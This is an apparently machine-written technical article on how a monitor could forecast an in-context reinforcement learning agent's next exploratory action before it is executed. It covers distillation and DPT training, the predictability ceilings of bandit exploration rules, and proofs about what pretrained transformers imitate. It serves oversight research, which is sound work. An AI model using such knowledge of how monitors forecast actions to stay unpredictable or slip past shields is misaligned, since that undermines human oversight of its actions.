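# Predicting an in-context learner's next exploratory action before it is executed

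## What an in-context learner is, and what predicting its next action means

An in-context learner is a machine-learning model that gets better at a task by conditioning on a record of what has happened so far, while its weights (the numerical parameters set by training) stay fixed. When the record consists of the model's own actions and the rewards they brought, this is called in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL). Such an agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it has not yet seen, and what it tries changes as the record grows. A monitor, which is a system that watches the agent and can intervene, may check each action once the agent proposes it. A shield, for example, blocks proposed actions that break a safety rule. Predicting the next exploratory action would let the monitor start earlier, before the agent has committed to that action.

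### Reinforcement learning, bandits and learning in context

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and the agent adjusts to collect more reward in the long run. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the agent's policy as the function that maps an observation to the distribution from which the agent draws its action. Usually the policy is a neural network, and learning means repeatedly changing the network's weights.

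The multi-armed bandit is the simplest task that requires exploration. The name comes from a gambler at a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", who has to spend money to find out which machine pays best. Each option, or arm, has an average reward that the agent does not know. In each round, the agent picks one arm and sees a reward from that arm only. An agent that always picks the arm with the best record may never discover a better one, but it gives up reward while it samples the others. In the standard version, pulling an arm does not change any of the arms, so if the agent's weights are fixed, any systematic change in its choices must come from its history.

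An ICRL agent encounters such a task after training. After t rounds, its history is D_t = ((A_1, R_1), …, (A_t, R_t)), the actions and rewards in order. The network maps this history to an action distribution π(a | D_t), which gives the probability of each possible next action. The agent draws an action, observes the reward, and appends the pair to the history. Moeini and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2016 and credit the name to *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which proposed that a policy conditioned on a long enough history is itself a learning algorithm.

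Researchers don't yet know why performance improves as the history grows. One hypothesis is that the forward pass (a single run of the input through the network) carries out some reinforcement learning algorithm on the history. Early systems did well only on tasks close to their training tasks, and Moeini and colleagues describe the possibility that these networks instead match a new task to similar training tasks and act as if they were in one of them. A forecaster with a good model of a general algorithm should be able to apply it to unfamiliar tasks, but forecasting a network that matches tasks requires knowing what its training tasks were.

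### Two training recipes

Algorithm Distillation (AD) is the recipe of Laskin and colleagues. They run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and save each complete learning history, from the clumsy start to the competent end. They then train a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict each action in those histories from what came before it. The loss is

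L(θ) = − Σ_n Σ_t log P_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t),

where n runs over tasks, h is the history and o the current observation. The context has to be long enough to span many episodes (an episode is one complete attempt at the task). Since the source algorithm keeps improving along the way, the transformer predicts its later actions well only if it captures how the policy improves. The source algorithms included an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which picks the arm with the highest estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty, and two neural-network methods.

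In one test, on bandits with 10 arms and 100 trials, rewards favoured odd-numbered arms 95% of the time during training and even-numbered arms 95% of the time at evaluation. AD still learned in context. A transformer with the same design, trained only on expert behaviour, did poorly on both kinds of task. This suggests that the model learns in context because it was trained on a record of learning, including the mistakes.

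AD is therefore already a way to predict the next action of a learner that explores. Running the source algorithm alongside an AD agent doesn't necessarily predict the agent's actions, though. Laskin and colleagues found that the distilled agent learned from less data than the source did, so the two must behave differently at some point. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024), which builds on AD, reports that the method needs data from thousands of training runs and that the in-context ability can fade as training continues.

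*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which is trained to predict optimal actions rather than to imitate an algorithm. For each training example, the researchers draw a task, collect interactions in it by any means, such as random play, and label them with the task's optimal action. The transformer learns to predict this label from the interactions at every history length. In the basic experiment, the tasks were five-armed bandits with average rewards uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the histories were up to 500 steps long.

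This objective has no explicit term for exploration, which arises from how Lee and colleagues run the trained model online. They sample each action from the model's predicted distribution. With an empty history, the model has no evidence favouring any arm, so the distribution is spread out and the sampled actions vary. The distribution narrows as results accumulate. They prove that, under idealised conditions, this is equivalent to posterior sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis about the task from the current beliefs and taking the best action under that hypothesis. An AD model's five probabilities therefore forecast what the source algorithm would do at this stage of its learning, while a DPT model's five probabilities estimate how likely each arm is to be the best.

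Moeini and colleagues also cover methods that train the history-dependent policy directly by reinforcement learning, without a dataset of labelled actions. Predicting the next action means the same thing for these methods, because the trained network also maps a history to an action distribution.

### Language models that learn from rewards in the prompt

Ordinary language models show similar behaviour without either recipe. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) turned text classification into a bandit task in which the model reads a query, picks one of 77 labels, and is told only whether it was right. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. Their method keeps only the successful episodes and includes each one in the prompt with a fixed probability, typically 0.1, redrawn for every query. The prompt is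 therefore random as well as the choice of label, so a monitor that had the complete log but not the actual prompt would condition on the wrong history. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) used a simpler scheme that puts every earlier response back into the prompt with its numerical reward, and reported gains on arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments.

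Researchers disagree about whether this counts as reinforcement learning. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) kept the earlier attempts in the prompt but flipped, randomized or removed the rewards, and the improvement curve stayed almost unchanged. In a stricter comparison, with identical attempts in every prompt, they tested six models on two sets of programming problems. Of 360 problem-model pairs, 14 improved in a way that depended on correct rewards, 133 improved regardless, and 213 did not improve. Monea and colleagues had found the reverse in classification, where removing or inverting the rewards eliminated nearly all the gain. Both findings may well hold because the tasks differ, with models labeling new queries in the classification study and repeatedly attempting the same program in the other.

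The most useful result for prediction in Kwon and colleagues' study is that including a model's earlier attempts in the prompt more than doubled how often it repeated them, from 16.3% to 34.3%. They sampled 500 programs per condition from one model and counted a repeat when a new program matched an earlier attempt after normalising the code. Correct reward labels only slightly changed which attempts the model repeated. On tasks like these, a forecaster who assumes that a language model's attempts will move towards higher reward could therefore do worse than one who expects it to repeat itself.

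### What makes an action exploratory

In *A k-armed Bandit Problem*, a section of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto call the action with the highest estimated value greedy. Choosing it is exploiting, and choosing any other action is exploring. So an exploratory action is any action other than the one that looks best given the history, whatever the agent's reason for taking it. Some behavioural scientists use a narrower definition. *Sex differences in learning from exploration* restricts the term to choices whose purpose is to learn about rewards. There is good reason to use the wider definition in monitoring, because a monitor often cannot establish an action's purpose, and a random slip can do as much damage as a deliberate experiment.

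The definition does not specify whose estimate determines which option looks best. Suppose arm A has paid out on 8 of 10 pulls and arm B on its only pull. By simple averages, B looks better (1.0 versus 0.8), so pulling A counts as exploration. A Bayesian observer who starts by assuming that every payout rate is equally likely estimates 0.75 for A and 0.67 for B, so for this observer pulling A is exploitation. The agent's own estimate, if it has one, may differ from both. The names of the options can bias a language model's estimate before it receives any reward, which is why Monea and colleagues ran some tests with meaningless labels such as "label5".

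Neuroscientists have had the same difficulty with animals. Shourkeshti, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Pupil size predicts exploration through critical slowing in prefrontal dynamics*, recorded two macaques over 21,793 trials of a three-armed bandit with drifting payouts. A common method fits a value-learning model to the choices and labels a choice exploratory if it disagrees with the fitted values. They object that this method's accuracy depends on knowing the computations behind the choice, which vary between individuals and over time. They instead use a hidden Markov model, which infers from the sequence of choices whether the animal is in an exploring or an exploiting state and makes no assumption about values. Its labels accounted for more of the variation in response times and neural activity. But it labels states, and an animal in the exploring state may still pick the arm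 with the best record. The two methods therefore count different choices as exploratory, and an accuracy figure for predicting "exploratory actions" is hard to interpret without knowing how those actions were identified.

Song and colleagues produce exploration in free text by instructing the model to give a response unlike all its previous ones. In one variant, they alternate this with an instruction to build on the best response so far. A monitor with access to this schedule can identify the exploratory turns in advance, but it still has to predict what the model will try.

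### When a monitor can make the forecast

The earliest useful point is before the agent's last result arrives. The agent has taken action A_t, the reward is outstanding, and the forecaster must average over what it might be:

P(A_{t+1} = a) = Σ_r P(R_t = r | D_{t−1}, A_t) · π(a | D_{t−1}, A_t, r).

Predicting an action before the preceding result is known requires a model of the environment as well as of the agent. Suppose an agent repeats an arm with probability 0.9 after a win and 0.2 after a loss. If wins and losses are equally likely, the forecast probability of a repeat is 0.55, barely better than a coin toss, although the agent is fairly predictable once the result is known.

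Once the result of the last action has arrived, everything that determines the next action is fixed except chance, even before the model starts computing. How much this helps a monitor predict the action depends on the type of agent. A transformer policy of the AD or DPT kind produces a probability for every action in one forward pass, as Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* Anyone who can run the same network on the same history can therefore compute the full action distribution, and only the random draw remains unknown. When Lee and colleagues use DPT offline, on a fixed set of past data, they take the most probable action instead of sampling, so a second run of the network predicts the action exactly.

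Agents that reason before acting are harder to read. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives language-model agents the same formal description, a policy from histories to action distributions, but notes that their trajectories consist largely of chains of thought, the text a model generates on the way to an answer. The probability of an action is then an average over all the chains c that the model might produce:

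π(a | D_t) = Σ_c P(c | D_t) · P(a | D_t, c).

A single forward pass doesn't compute this sum, and there are far too many possible chains to list, but a forecaster can estimate it by sampling. With 100 independent chains, the estimate for an action whose true probability is 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.05. That precision is tolerable for common actions but poor for rare ones.

When the model reasons before acting, the monitor can also make a later forecast, after the chain of thought has begun but before the model emits the action, using the text so far. That text can point to an action that the model later drops. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) contains an example from a model with extra training in predicting how software environments respond. While configuring a mail server, the model considered changing one setting, correctly predicted in its reasoning that this alone would fail, and moved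 on to another setting before executing anything. These later forecasts should be sharper on average, but they leave the monitor less time to act.

### Scoring a forecast, and ways of making one

Top-1 accuracy is how often the agent takes the action that the forecaster rated most likely. For agents that use software tools, the usual counterpart is exact match, or Hit@1, which requires a single predicted tool call to have the same tool name and arguments as the real one. This test is strict because a search query with one word changed counts as a miss.

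Both measures ignore how confident the forecast was, but log loss takes this into account. It is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the action actually taken, and lower is better. AD's training loss is the log loss on the source algorithm's actions. DPT instead minimises log loss on the best action in the task, so we can infer little from a low training loss about how predictable the DPT agent itself will be. A forecaster is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in five of the actions it gives 20% occurs. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, since a forecaster can simply predict each action's overall frequency at every step.

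If an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a forecaster who knows these probabilities exactly gets 60% top-1 accuracy and a log loss of about 0.90 (in natural logarithms), compared with 1.10 for one who rates all three actions equally likely. The forecaster's 40% error rate is due to the agent's randomness, not a fault in the forecast. But if an agent takes the best-looking action nine times in ten, a forecaster who always predicts that action gets 90% accuracy while missing every exploratory action. Monitoring exploration therefore requires a separate score for the exploratory steps.

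The monitor can produce the forecast in three broad ways. It can query a copy by running the same model again on the same history, which requires the exact prompt and either the weights or access to the same hosted model. It can read the internals, usually with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to recover a quantity such as an action's estimated value from the network's activations. Or it can model the strategy, either by fitting a known exploration rule to the agent's past choices or by training a surrogate model to imitate them. Modelling the strategy can work from the log of actions and results alone, so it is the only method available to an outsider who cannot run the agent or see inside it.

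## How predictable each exploration strategy is in principle

Even a forecaster who knows an agent's exploration rule and its full history can't predict a random draw. The best achievable top-1 accuracy on any step is the probability of the agent's most likely action,

max_a π(a | D_t).

At each step, a forecaster's expected accuracy can't exceed the probability of the learner's most likely action. Guessing at random can't beat this limit, because the expected accuracy is then an average of the individual actions' probabilities. Over many steps, the ceiling is the average of these maximum probabilities. It depends on the exploration rule, and whether trained transformers follow any of the standard rules is a separate empirical question.

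One example can illustrate all the rules. An agent has pulled arm A twelve times (8 successes, 4 failures) and arm B twice (1 success, 1 failure). A success gives a reward of 1 and a failure gives 0, so the average reward is 0.667 for A and 0.5 for B. A looks better, so pulling B would be the exploratory action.

### Greedy choice and UCB1

A greedy agent never explores and always picks the arm with the highest estimate, argmax_k μ̂_k, where μ̂_k is its estimate for arm k. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), the estimate is the mean of the agent's beliefs about the arm. With uniform priors (every success rate equally likely at the start), that mean is 9/14 ≈ 0.643 for A and 2/4 = 0.5 for B, so an observer with the log can predict with certainty that the agent will pick A.

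Each step a greedy agent takes follows from its history, but the whole course of its learning is harder to predict from the start, because early luck decides which arm it gets stuck on. Russo and colleagues simulated such an agent ten thousand times on three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and it did not always settle on the best one. Two early successes on the worst arm are enough to keep the agent there, because the untried arms still have an estimated success rate of 0.5.

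Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, defined the best-known upper confidence bound rule, UCB1, which pulls each arm once and then always takes the arm with the highest score

x̄_j + √(2 ln t / n_j),

where x̄_j is the arm's average reward, the square root is the bonus, n_j the number of times the agent has pulled it, and t the total number of pulls so far. In the example, t = 14:

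A: 0.667 + √(2 ln 14 / 12) ≈ 0.667 + 0.663 = 1.33

B: 0.500 + √(2 ln 14 / 2) ≈ 0.500 + 1.625 = 2.12

UCB1 is certain to pick B. An observer who knows the rule can therefore always predict this exploratory action, whereas assuming that the agent takes the best-looking arm always gives the wrong prediction. Auer and his co-authors call the policy deterministic and prove that its regret, the expected loss from not always playing the best arm, grows only logarithmically with the number of pulls. An agent can therefore explore efficiently and still be fully predictable.

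Here the observer can predict that UCB1 will choose B for the next three pulls, whatever the rewards, because B would still score 1.68 against 1.34 for A after one failure, and 1.43 against 1.35 after two. UCB1 would return to A on the fourth pull only if all three failed, which would leave A at 1.35 and B at 1.26.

Ties are the exception to this. Arms with identical records have identical scores, so ties are common when histories are short and rewards are 0 or 1. The ceiling on prediction accuracy stays the same if the agent breaks ties in a fixed order that the observer knows, but it falls to 1/m if the agent chooses uniformly at random among m tied arms.

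### Epsilon-greedy and softmax

An epsilon-greedy agent takes the best-looking arm with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly among all K arms, including the best-looking one. The top arm's total probability, and so the ceiling, is

1 − ε + ε/K.

With ε = 0.1 and two arms, the observer can be right at most 95% of the time, by predicting A at every step. With K > 2 arms, the observer can't predict which exploratory action is coming, as well as when. An observer who knew that the next action would be exploratory would still name the right arm only one time in K − 1.

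Softmax, or Boltzmann exploration, spreads the probability according to the estimated values. The formula in *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) is

p_i = exp(μ̂_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(μ̂_j / τ),

where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. At τ = 0 the rule becomes greedy, and as τ grows it approaches a uniform pick. At τ = 0.1, the gap of 0.167 between the two averages gives A a probability of 84.1%. At τ = 1 it gives A only 54.2%. The formula takes no account of how many pulls stand behind each average, so B's thin record has no effect on its chances.

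### Thompson sampling

Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, studied how to compare two success rates from small samples when someone has to act before more data can be collected. Posterior sampling, the rule now named after him, draws a success rate for each arm of a bandit from the posterior and picks the arm with the highest draw. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves that this is equivalent in distribution to computing the probability that each arm is the best and then picking arms with those probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the prior and the history, so an observer who knows both can calculate them exactly.

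For arms that pay 0 or 1, the calculation is short. With a uniform prior, the beliefs about an arm with S successes and F failures follow a Beta(S+1, F+1) distribution, so A has Beta(9, 5) and B has Beta(2, 2). Their densities are 6435 x⁸(1−x)⁴ and 6y(1−y). The probability that B is the better arm is

P(B > A) = ∫₀¹ 6435 x⁸(1−x)⁴ [ ∫ₓ¹ 6y(1−y) dy ] dx.

The inner integral is the chance that B's rate exceeds a given x, and it equals (1−x)²(1+2x). This leaves

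P(B > A) = 6435 ∫₀¹ x⁸(1−x)⁶(1+2x) dx = 1/7 + 9/56 = 17/56 ≈ 0.304.

Miller (2015) derives a closed-form sum in *Formulas for Bayesian A/B Testing* that gives the same two terms, and he extends it to three and four arms. Clinical trials use the same quantity. Cook (2005) explains in *Exact Calculation of Beta Inequalities* that in a simple adaptive trial, the probability of assigning a patient to a treatment equals the probability that the treatment is the better one.

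The agent thus picks B with probability 0.304, so no observer can exceed 69.6% top-1 accuracy on this step. The entropy of the choice is about 0.89 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin. An observer who imitated the agent by making its own independent draw would match it only 57.7% of the time (0.696² + 0.304²), and two copies of the agent drawing independently would agree on this step equally often.

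The table compares the rules on this history and on one with the same success rates but ten times as many pulls of each arm (80 successes and 40 failures for A, 10 and 10 for B).

| Rule | Probability of B | Best top-1 accuracy | Entropy (bits) | Best top-1 accuracy with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| UCB1 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.29 | 95% |
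| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.159 | 84.1% | 0.63 | 84.1% |
| Thompson sampling, uniform priors | 0.304 | 69.6% | 0.89 | 92.6% |

Thompson sampling has the lowest ceiling on the short history, but its exploratory actions can be easier to predict than those of epsilon-greedy or softmax. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that has tried two actions a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third action five times, with 2 successes. Thompson sampling picks the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The overall ceiling is therefore 82%, but if the agent explores, it almost certainly tries the third action. With epsilon-greedy or softmax, an observer would have to guess between the second and third actions. Epsilon-greedy divides its exploration equally between them, and softmax gives them the same probability because both have averaged 0.4.

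### How evidence and the number of arms move the ceiling

Thompson sampling becomes more predictable as evidence builds up (last column of the table), because the agent's beliefs narrow and the weaker arm's chance of being best shrinks. Softmax at a fixed temperature and epsilon-greedy at a fixed ε stay as random as before. Auer and colleagues also analyse a version of epsilon-greedy in which ε falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of pulls, so the observer's unavoidable error falls in the same proportion.

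Small implementation details can limit how predictable a strategy becomes. In *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026), the Thompson sampler gives every arm a probability of at least 0.01 so that exploration never stops. With two arms, this keeps the ceiling on prediction accuracy at or below 99%. A forecaster that ignored this minimum would sometimes give almost no probability to an action that does occur, which would greatly increase its log loss.

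Evidence also does not help in the same way when the arms are equally good. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2021) derives the exact probabilities for Thompson sampling on two identical arms in two extreme cases. In one, every pull fails, and the chance of picking arm 1 next is (n₂+1)/(n₁+n₂+2), where n₁ and n₂ are the number of times each arm has been pulled. The rule favours whichever arm it has tried less, so the counts even out and the ceiling on prediction accuracy settles near 50%, however long the history grows.

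If every pull succeeds, the chance of pulling arm 1 is (n₁+1)/(n₁+n₂+2), so the agent favours whichever arm it has tried more. Kalvit and Zeevi prove that arm 1's share of the pulls is then equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent may become almost perfectly predictable in one run and stay close to a coin toss in another. Averaged over runs, the ceiling on prediction accuracy approaches 75%. The two arms are identical in both cases, so the difference between the 50% and 75% ceilings comes only from the level of reward.

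Under UCB, by contrast, they show that two identical arms end up with equal shares of the pulls, though very slowly. Much of UCB's predictability depends on the observer having the full history. An observer with that history could compute both arms' scores and name the next pull, while one who knew only the shares could predict it no better than a coin toss.

Adding arms quickly lowers the ceiling on prediction accuracy for Thompson sampling. Suppose the agent in the main example has more arms with B's record of one success and one failure. The probability that it picks A falls from 69.6% with two arms to 51.2% with three, 39.2% with four and about 12.5% with ten. A remains the most likely choice in each case, so these probabilities are also the ceilings. If all ten arms had identical records, the ceiling would be 10% and the entropy 3.3 bits. UCB1 is about as hard to predict with ten arms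 unless the observer knows how it breaks ties. With A and nine copies of B, it is certain to pick one of the nine, but if it breaks ties at random, an observer can name the right one only 11% of the time.

### What an observer loses without the settings

So far the observer has known every setting of the rule, but in practice designers choose these settings freely. Auer and colleagues found no single value of epsilon-greedy's tuning constant that worked reasonably well on all seven of their test problems, so they searched for a good value on each. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) describes the prior in Thompson sampling as essentially one more parameter of the algorithm. Having to guess a setting makes the observer's predictions worse, by an amount that depends heavily on which setting it is.

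An observer who doesn't know the temperature loses no top-1 accuracy, because softmax gives the best-looking arm the highest probability whatever τ is. The same goes for epsilon-greedy and ε. But assuming the wrong temperature makes the predicted probabilities wrong. An observer who assumes τ = 1 for an agent that uses τ = 0.1 expects B 46% of the time, although the agent picks it only 16% of the time, and so would raise far too many warnings about exploration. The error grows gradually as the assumed temperature moves away from the true one, because, as *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) points out, softmax probabilities change smoothly, unlike those of UCB and epsilon-greedy.

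An observer who knows the value of τ can still mispredict the agent by using the wrong convention. *Target-Aware Bandit Allocation for Scalable Surrogate Optimization in Chemical Space* (2026) writes softmax as exp(τ μ̂), with τ as an inverse temperature. Under that formula, τ = 0.1 gives A a probability of 50.4%, rather than the 84.1% it gets when the estimates are divided by τ. Some agents also change the temperature as they learn. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) shows that any schedule that only raises or only lowers the temperature makes the agent either spend too long on poor arms or fail to find the best one, and proposes a separate rate for each arm. The observer then has to work out several quantities, and the agent can favour an arm other than the one with the best average.

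An unknown prior is more serious because it can change which arm the agent is most likely to pick. Suppose the Thompson sampler starts with an optimistic Beta(5, 1) prior, as if it had already seen four successes on each arm. It then picks B with probability 58.6%, compared with 30.4% under uniform priors. With a pessimistic Beta(1, 5) prior, the probability is 9.7%. If the agent is optimistic, an observer who assumes uniform priors predicts A and is right 41.4% of the time, while an observer who knows the prior predicts B and is right 58.6% of the time. More data reduces the problem. With ten times as much, the optimistic agent picks B 17.7% of the time and the agent with uniform priors 7.4%, so both observers predict A.

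The rule may also include a modification that the prior doesn't specify. Cook describes trials that raise the two probabilities to a power λ and rescale them. In the example, A's probability is 60% at λ = 0.5 and 84% at λ = 2.

For UCB, the unknown setting is the size of the bonus. Kalvit and Zeevi write it as √(ρ ln t / n), with ρ = 2 for UCB1, while *Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning in Large POMDPs using Thompson Sampling* (2019) puts a free constant in front of the square root. In the main example, the value hardly matters, since UCB picks B for every ρ above about 0.06. But after B has failed three more times, an agent with ρ = 2 returns to A and one with ρ = 4 stays with B. An observer with the wrong constant can therefore predict correctly for a long time and then make a fully confident wrong prediction at the step where the agent switches. An observer who assumes the wrong variant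 of the rule can make the same mistake. Auer and colleagues' UCB1-TUNED, which uses a smaller bonus based on the variance of the rewards, also picks B in the main example but goes back to A after a single failure.

### Randomness in the draw and ignorance of the rule

An observer can thus be wrong because the agent's choice is random or because the observer has the wrong rule or settings. Log loss separates the two. If the agent's true probabilities are π and the forecast is q, the expected log loss is

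−Σ_a π(a) log₂ q(a) = H(π) + KL(π ‖ q).

H(π) is the entropy of the agent's own choice, and it is the expected log loss of even a perfect forecaster. KL(π ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the additional loss from a wrong forecast q, and it is zero when q = π. For the optimistic Thompson sampler and the observer who assumes uniform priors, the entropy is 0.98 bits and the additional loss is 0.25 bits. The total of 1.22 bits is worse than the 1 bit the observer would incur by giving both arms even odds.

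Watching more of the agent's choices can remove the extra prediction loss but not the entropy. An observer can learn a deterministic rule very quickly. Suppose a UCB agent has ρ = 2, which the observer doesn't know, and it pulls B three more times, fails each time, and then returns to A. From these four choices, the observer can infer that ρ is between about 1.4 and 3.1, because an agent with a lower value would not have pulled B the third time and one with a higher value would not have returned to A.

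The settings of random rules take longer to infer. At histories like the one in the example, each choice by the optimistic Thompson sampler provides an average of 0.25 bits of evidence against the uniform prior, so it takes about 18 choices to reach odds of 20 to 1. The observer should collect these choices from the early steps of many tasks, when the prior still affects what the sampler chooses.

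Telling the strategies apart also requires varied histories. In the example, softmax with τ = 0.2 picks A 69.7% of the time and Thompson sampling picks it 69.6% of the time, so no realistic number of repeats at that one history would distinguish them. If the history contains ten times as much data, softmax still picks A 69.7% of the time, but Thompson sampling picks it 92.6% of the time.

The entropy can still fall as the agent learns. A Thompson sampler's choices become less random as it sees more rewards, whether or not the observer has studied the rule. An observer could predict the draw itself only with information from outside the history, such as the seed of the random-number generator.

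Whether a monitor that predicts 70% of an agent's choices can do better depends on how the agent explores. If the agent is a Thompson sampler facing histories like the one in the example, a better model of the agent would not improve accuracy. If the agent uses UCB1, the remaining 30% is all the monitor's error. Restarting the agent many times from one saved history, with fresh random draws, would show which case applies. The Thompson sampler would pick B in about three runs out of ten, while the UCB1 agent would make the same choice every time, barring ties.

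## What pretraining is proved to make a transformer do

Theorists have tried to work out which exploration rule a transformer will follow, given how it was trained. A proof that held for a deployed agent would let a monitor forecast the agent's actions by running a known rule on the log, without access to the network. The existing proofs concern three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that some setting of the weights makes a transformer carry out a given algorithm, the second is that training finds such a setting, and the third is that the deployed model keeps following the algorithm on histories unlike those in its training data.

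### Why an ideal DPT is a posterior sampler

In the best-known result, Lee and colleagues prove that an ideal Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) is equivalent to a posterior sampler. In the bandit case, let T(τ) be the distribution of training tasks, D the history that a data collector produces in task τ, and a* the task's best arm, which DPT learns to predict. A network minimises its log loss on these labels by outputting P(a* | D), the share of examples with history D whose label is a*. The theorem assumes that the trained network outputs exactly this probability for every history.

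The proof then has to show that a posterior sampler would use the same probability. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a training example with history D came from task τ is

P(τ | D) ∝ T(τ) · Π_j p_τ(r_j | a_j) · Π_j c(a_j | D_{j−1}, τ),

where p_τ is the probability of the reward and c is the probability that the data collector chose that arm. A posterior sampler with prior T uses only the first two factors. If c doesn't depend on τ, the third factor is the same for every task and cancels, so both posteriors agree. The network's probability for an arm is then the posterior probability that the arm is best, which is how often a posterior sampler picks it.

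Lee and colleagues call data "compliant" if the collector's choices depend only on the history so far and not on hidden knowledge of the task. Random play and ordinary learning algorithms both produce compliant data. Non-compliant data can greatly change what the network does. In the earlier example, arm A had 8 successes in 12 pulls and arm B had 1 in 2. With uniformly distributed success rates in training and compliant data, the ideal network picks B with probability 0.304. If the collector had instead known the better arm and pulled it 75% of the time, the pull counts alone would favour A being the better arm by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, and the network would pick B about seven times in a million.

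An experiment by Lee and colleagues also supports this. They trained a second model on data that favoured the optimal arm and tested both models on fixed datasets. The second model behaved like a lower confidence bound rule, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty instead of adding a bonus, while the original still resembled Thompson sampling.

In tasks with several steps, a posterior sampler draws one hypothesis at the start of an episode and acts on it until the end, so its actions within the episode are correlated. A network that draws a fresh action at every step could lose this correlation, so the theorem covers a modified DPT that also conditions on the states and actions so far in the current episode. The proof is by induction. If both procedures produce the same distribution of sequences up to step h − 1, then conditioning on such a sequence gives both the same posterior over tasks,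 so their distributions also match at step h. Lee and colleagues used the version without the extra input in their experiments, and they describe it as an approximation. For bandits, the two versions are identical.

If the theorem holds for an agent, a monitor needs the distribution of training tasks, which is the agent's prior. It doesn't need details of how the training histories were collected, because Lee and colleagues prove that two compliant collectors lead to the same ideal network if they can produce the same histories. A textbook Thompson sampler may still predict the agent's actions slightly wrongly. The one that Lee and colleagues compared with DPT used a Gaussian prior that matched only the mean and variance of the true uniform prior.

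Exact fit is the more demanding assumption. Lee and colleagues justify it with a standard statistical bound for a finite set F of candidate models that includes the true conditional distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model M satisfies

E ‖M − P‖₁² ≤ 8 ln(|F|/δ) / N,

where N is the number of training examples and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Their bandit experiment used 100,000 examples. If ln(|F|/δ) were 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the bound would be 0.08. That allows a typical summed difference of 0.28, which means 14 percentage points of probability on the wrong arms. The bound also applies only to the average over training histories, so the error on a rare history could be much larger.

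### Imitation up to a mismatch factor

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, replace exact fit with an explicit error bound and treat DPT and Algorithm Distillation (AD) in one framework. In their setting one algorithm collects the histories and an expert labels every step with an action. The expert may see things that the network can't, such as the rest of the trajectory or the identity of the task. The network therefore learns the expert's average behaviour given the visible history:

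Ē(a | D_{t−1}) = E[ expert's probability of a at step t | D_{t−1} ].

In AD, the expert is the source algorithm, which uses only the visible history, so averaging the expert's choices given that history yields the same algorithm. In DPT, the expert picks the best action, and averaging over the tasks that fit the history gives Thompson sampling. Lin and colleagues add a third case, in which designers don't know the best action and estimate it from the complete trajectory. The network still approximates Thompson sampling if these estimates follow nearly the same distribution as the true posterior.

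Their main theorem bounds the distance between the trained network's action distribution and Ē. Averaged over the T steps of a run, and over the histories that Ē would produce, it is at most

c √R · ( √( ln(𝒩T/δ) / n ) + √ε ).

Here n is the number of training trajectories, 𝒩 measures how rich the class of candidate networks is, ε measures how far the best of them is from Ē, and c is a constant. The Hellinger distance in the bound is at least as large as the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Forecasting with Ē instead of the network lowers top-1 accuracy by at most twice the total variation distance, so an average distance of 0.05 lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

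The factor R measures the mismatch between the histories in the training data and those that Ē would produce. It is 1 for AD, where both come from the same algorithm, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the length of the run. If the data come from uniformly random pulls of two arms and the target rule is deterministic, each step doubles R. After 20 steps R is about a million, and the designer needs about a million times as many trajectories for the same bound. Including trajectories from the target rule in the training data prevents this growth. If they make up one in ten, R can't exceed 10.

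Lin and colleagues used Thompson sampling for 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the data in five-armed bandits. The network's regret rose as the mismatch grew, as the theory predicts. But even with purely random data, the network imitated Thompson sampling for about the first 30 steps, which is better than the bound suggests.

The bound is too loose to provide an error bar for a real network. For one of the algorithms the paper studies, ln 𝒩 can grow as T^3.5 d² A³, where d is the number of features describing an action and A is the number of actions. The paper's experiment used T = 200, d = 5 and A = 10, which makes this expression nearly 3 trillion before constants and logarithms. The number of training trajectories would have to exceed that for the bound to mean much, and the experiment used 100,000. The network still achieved regret close to that of its source algorithm, even though it was also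 far smaller than the networks in the proof. The theorem therefore shows what the network is learning to imitate, but not how closely it does so after a realistic amount of training.

### Which algorithms a transformer can represent

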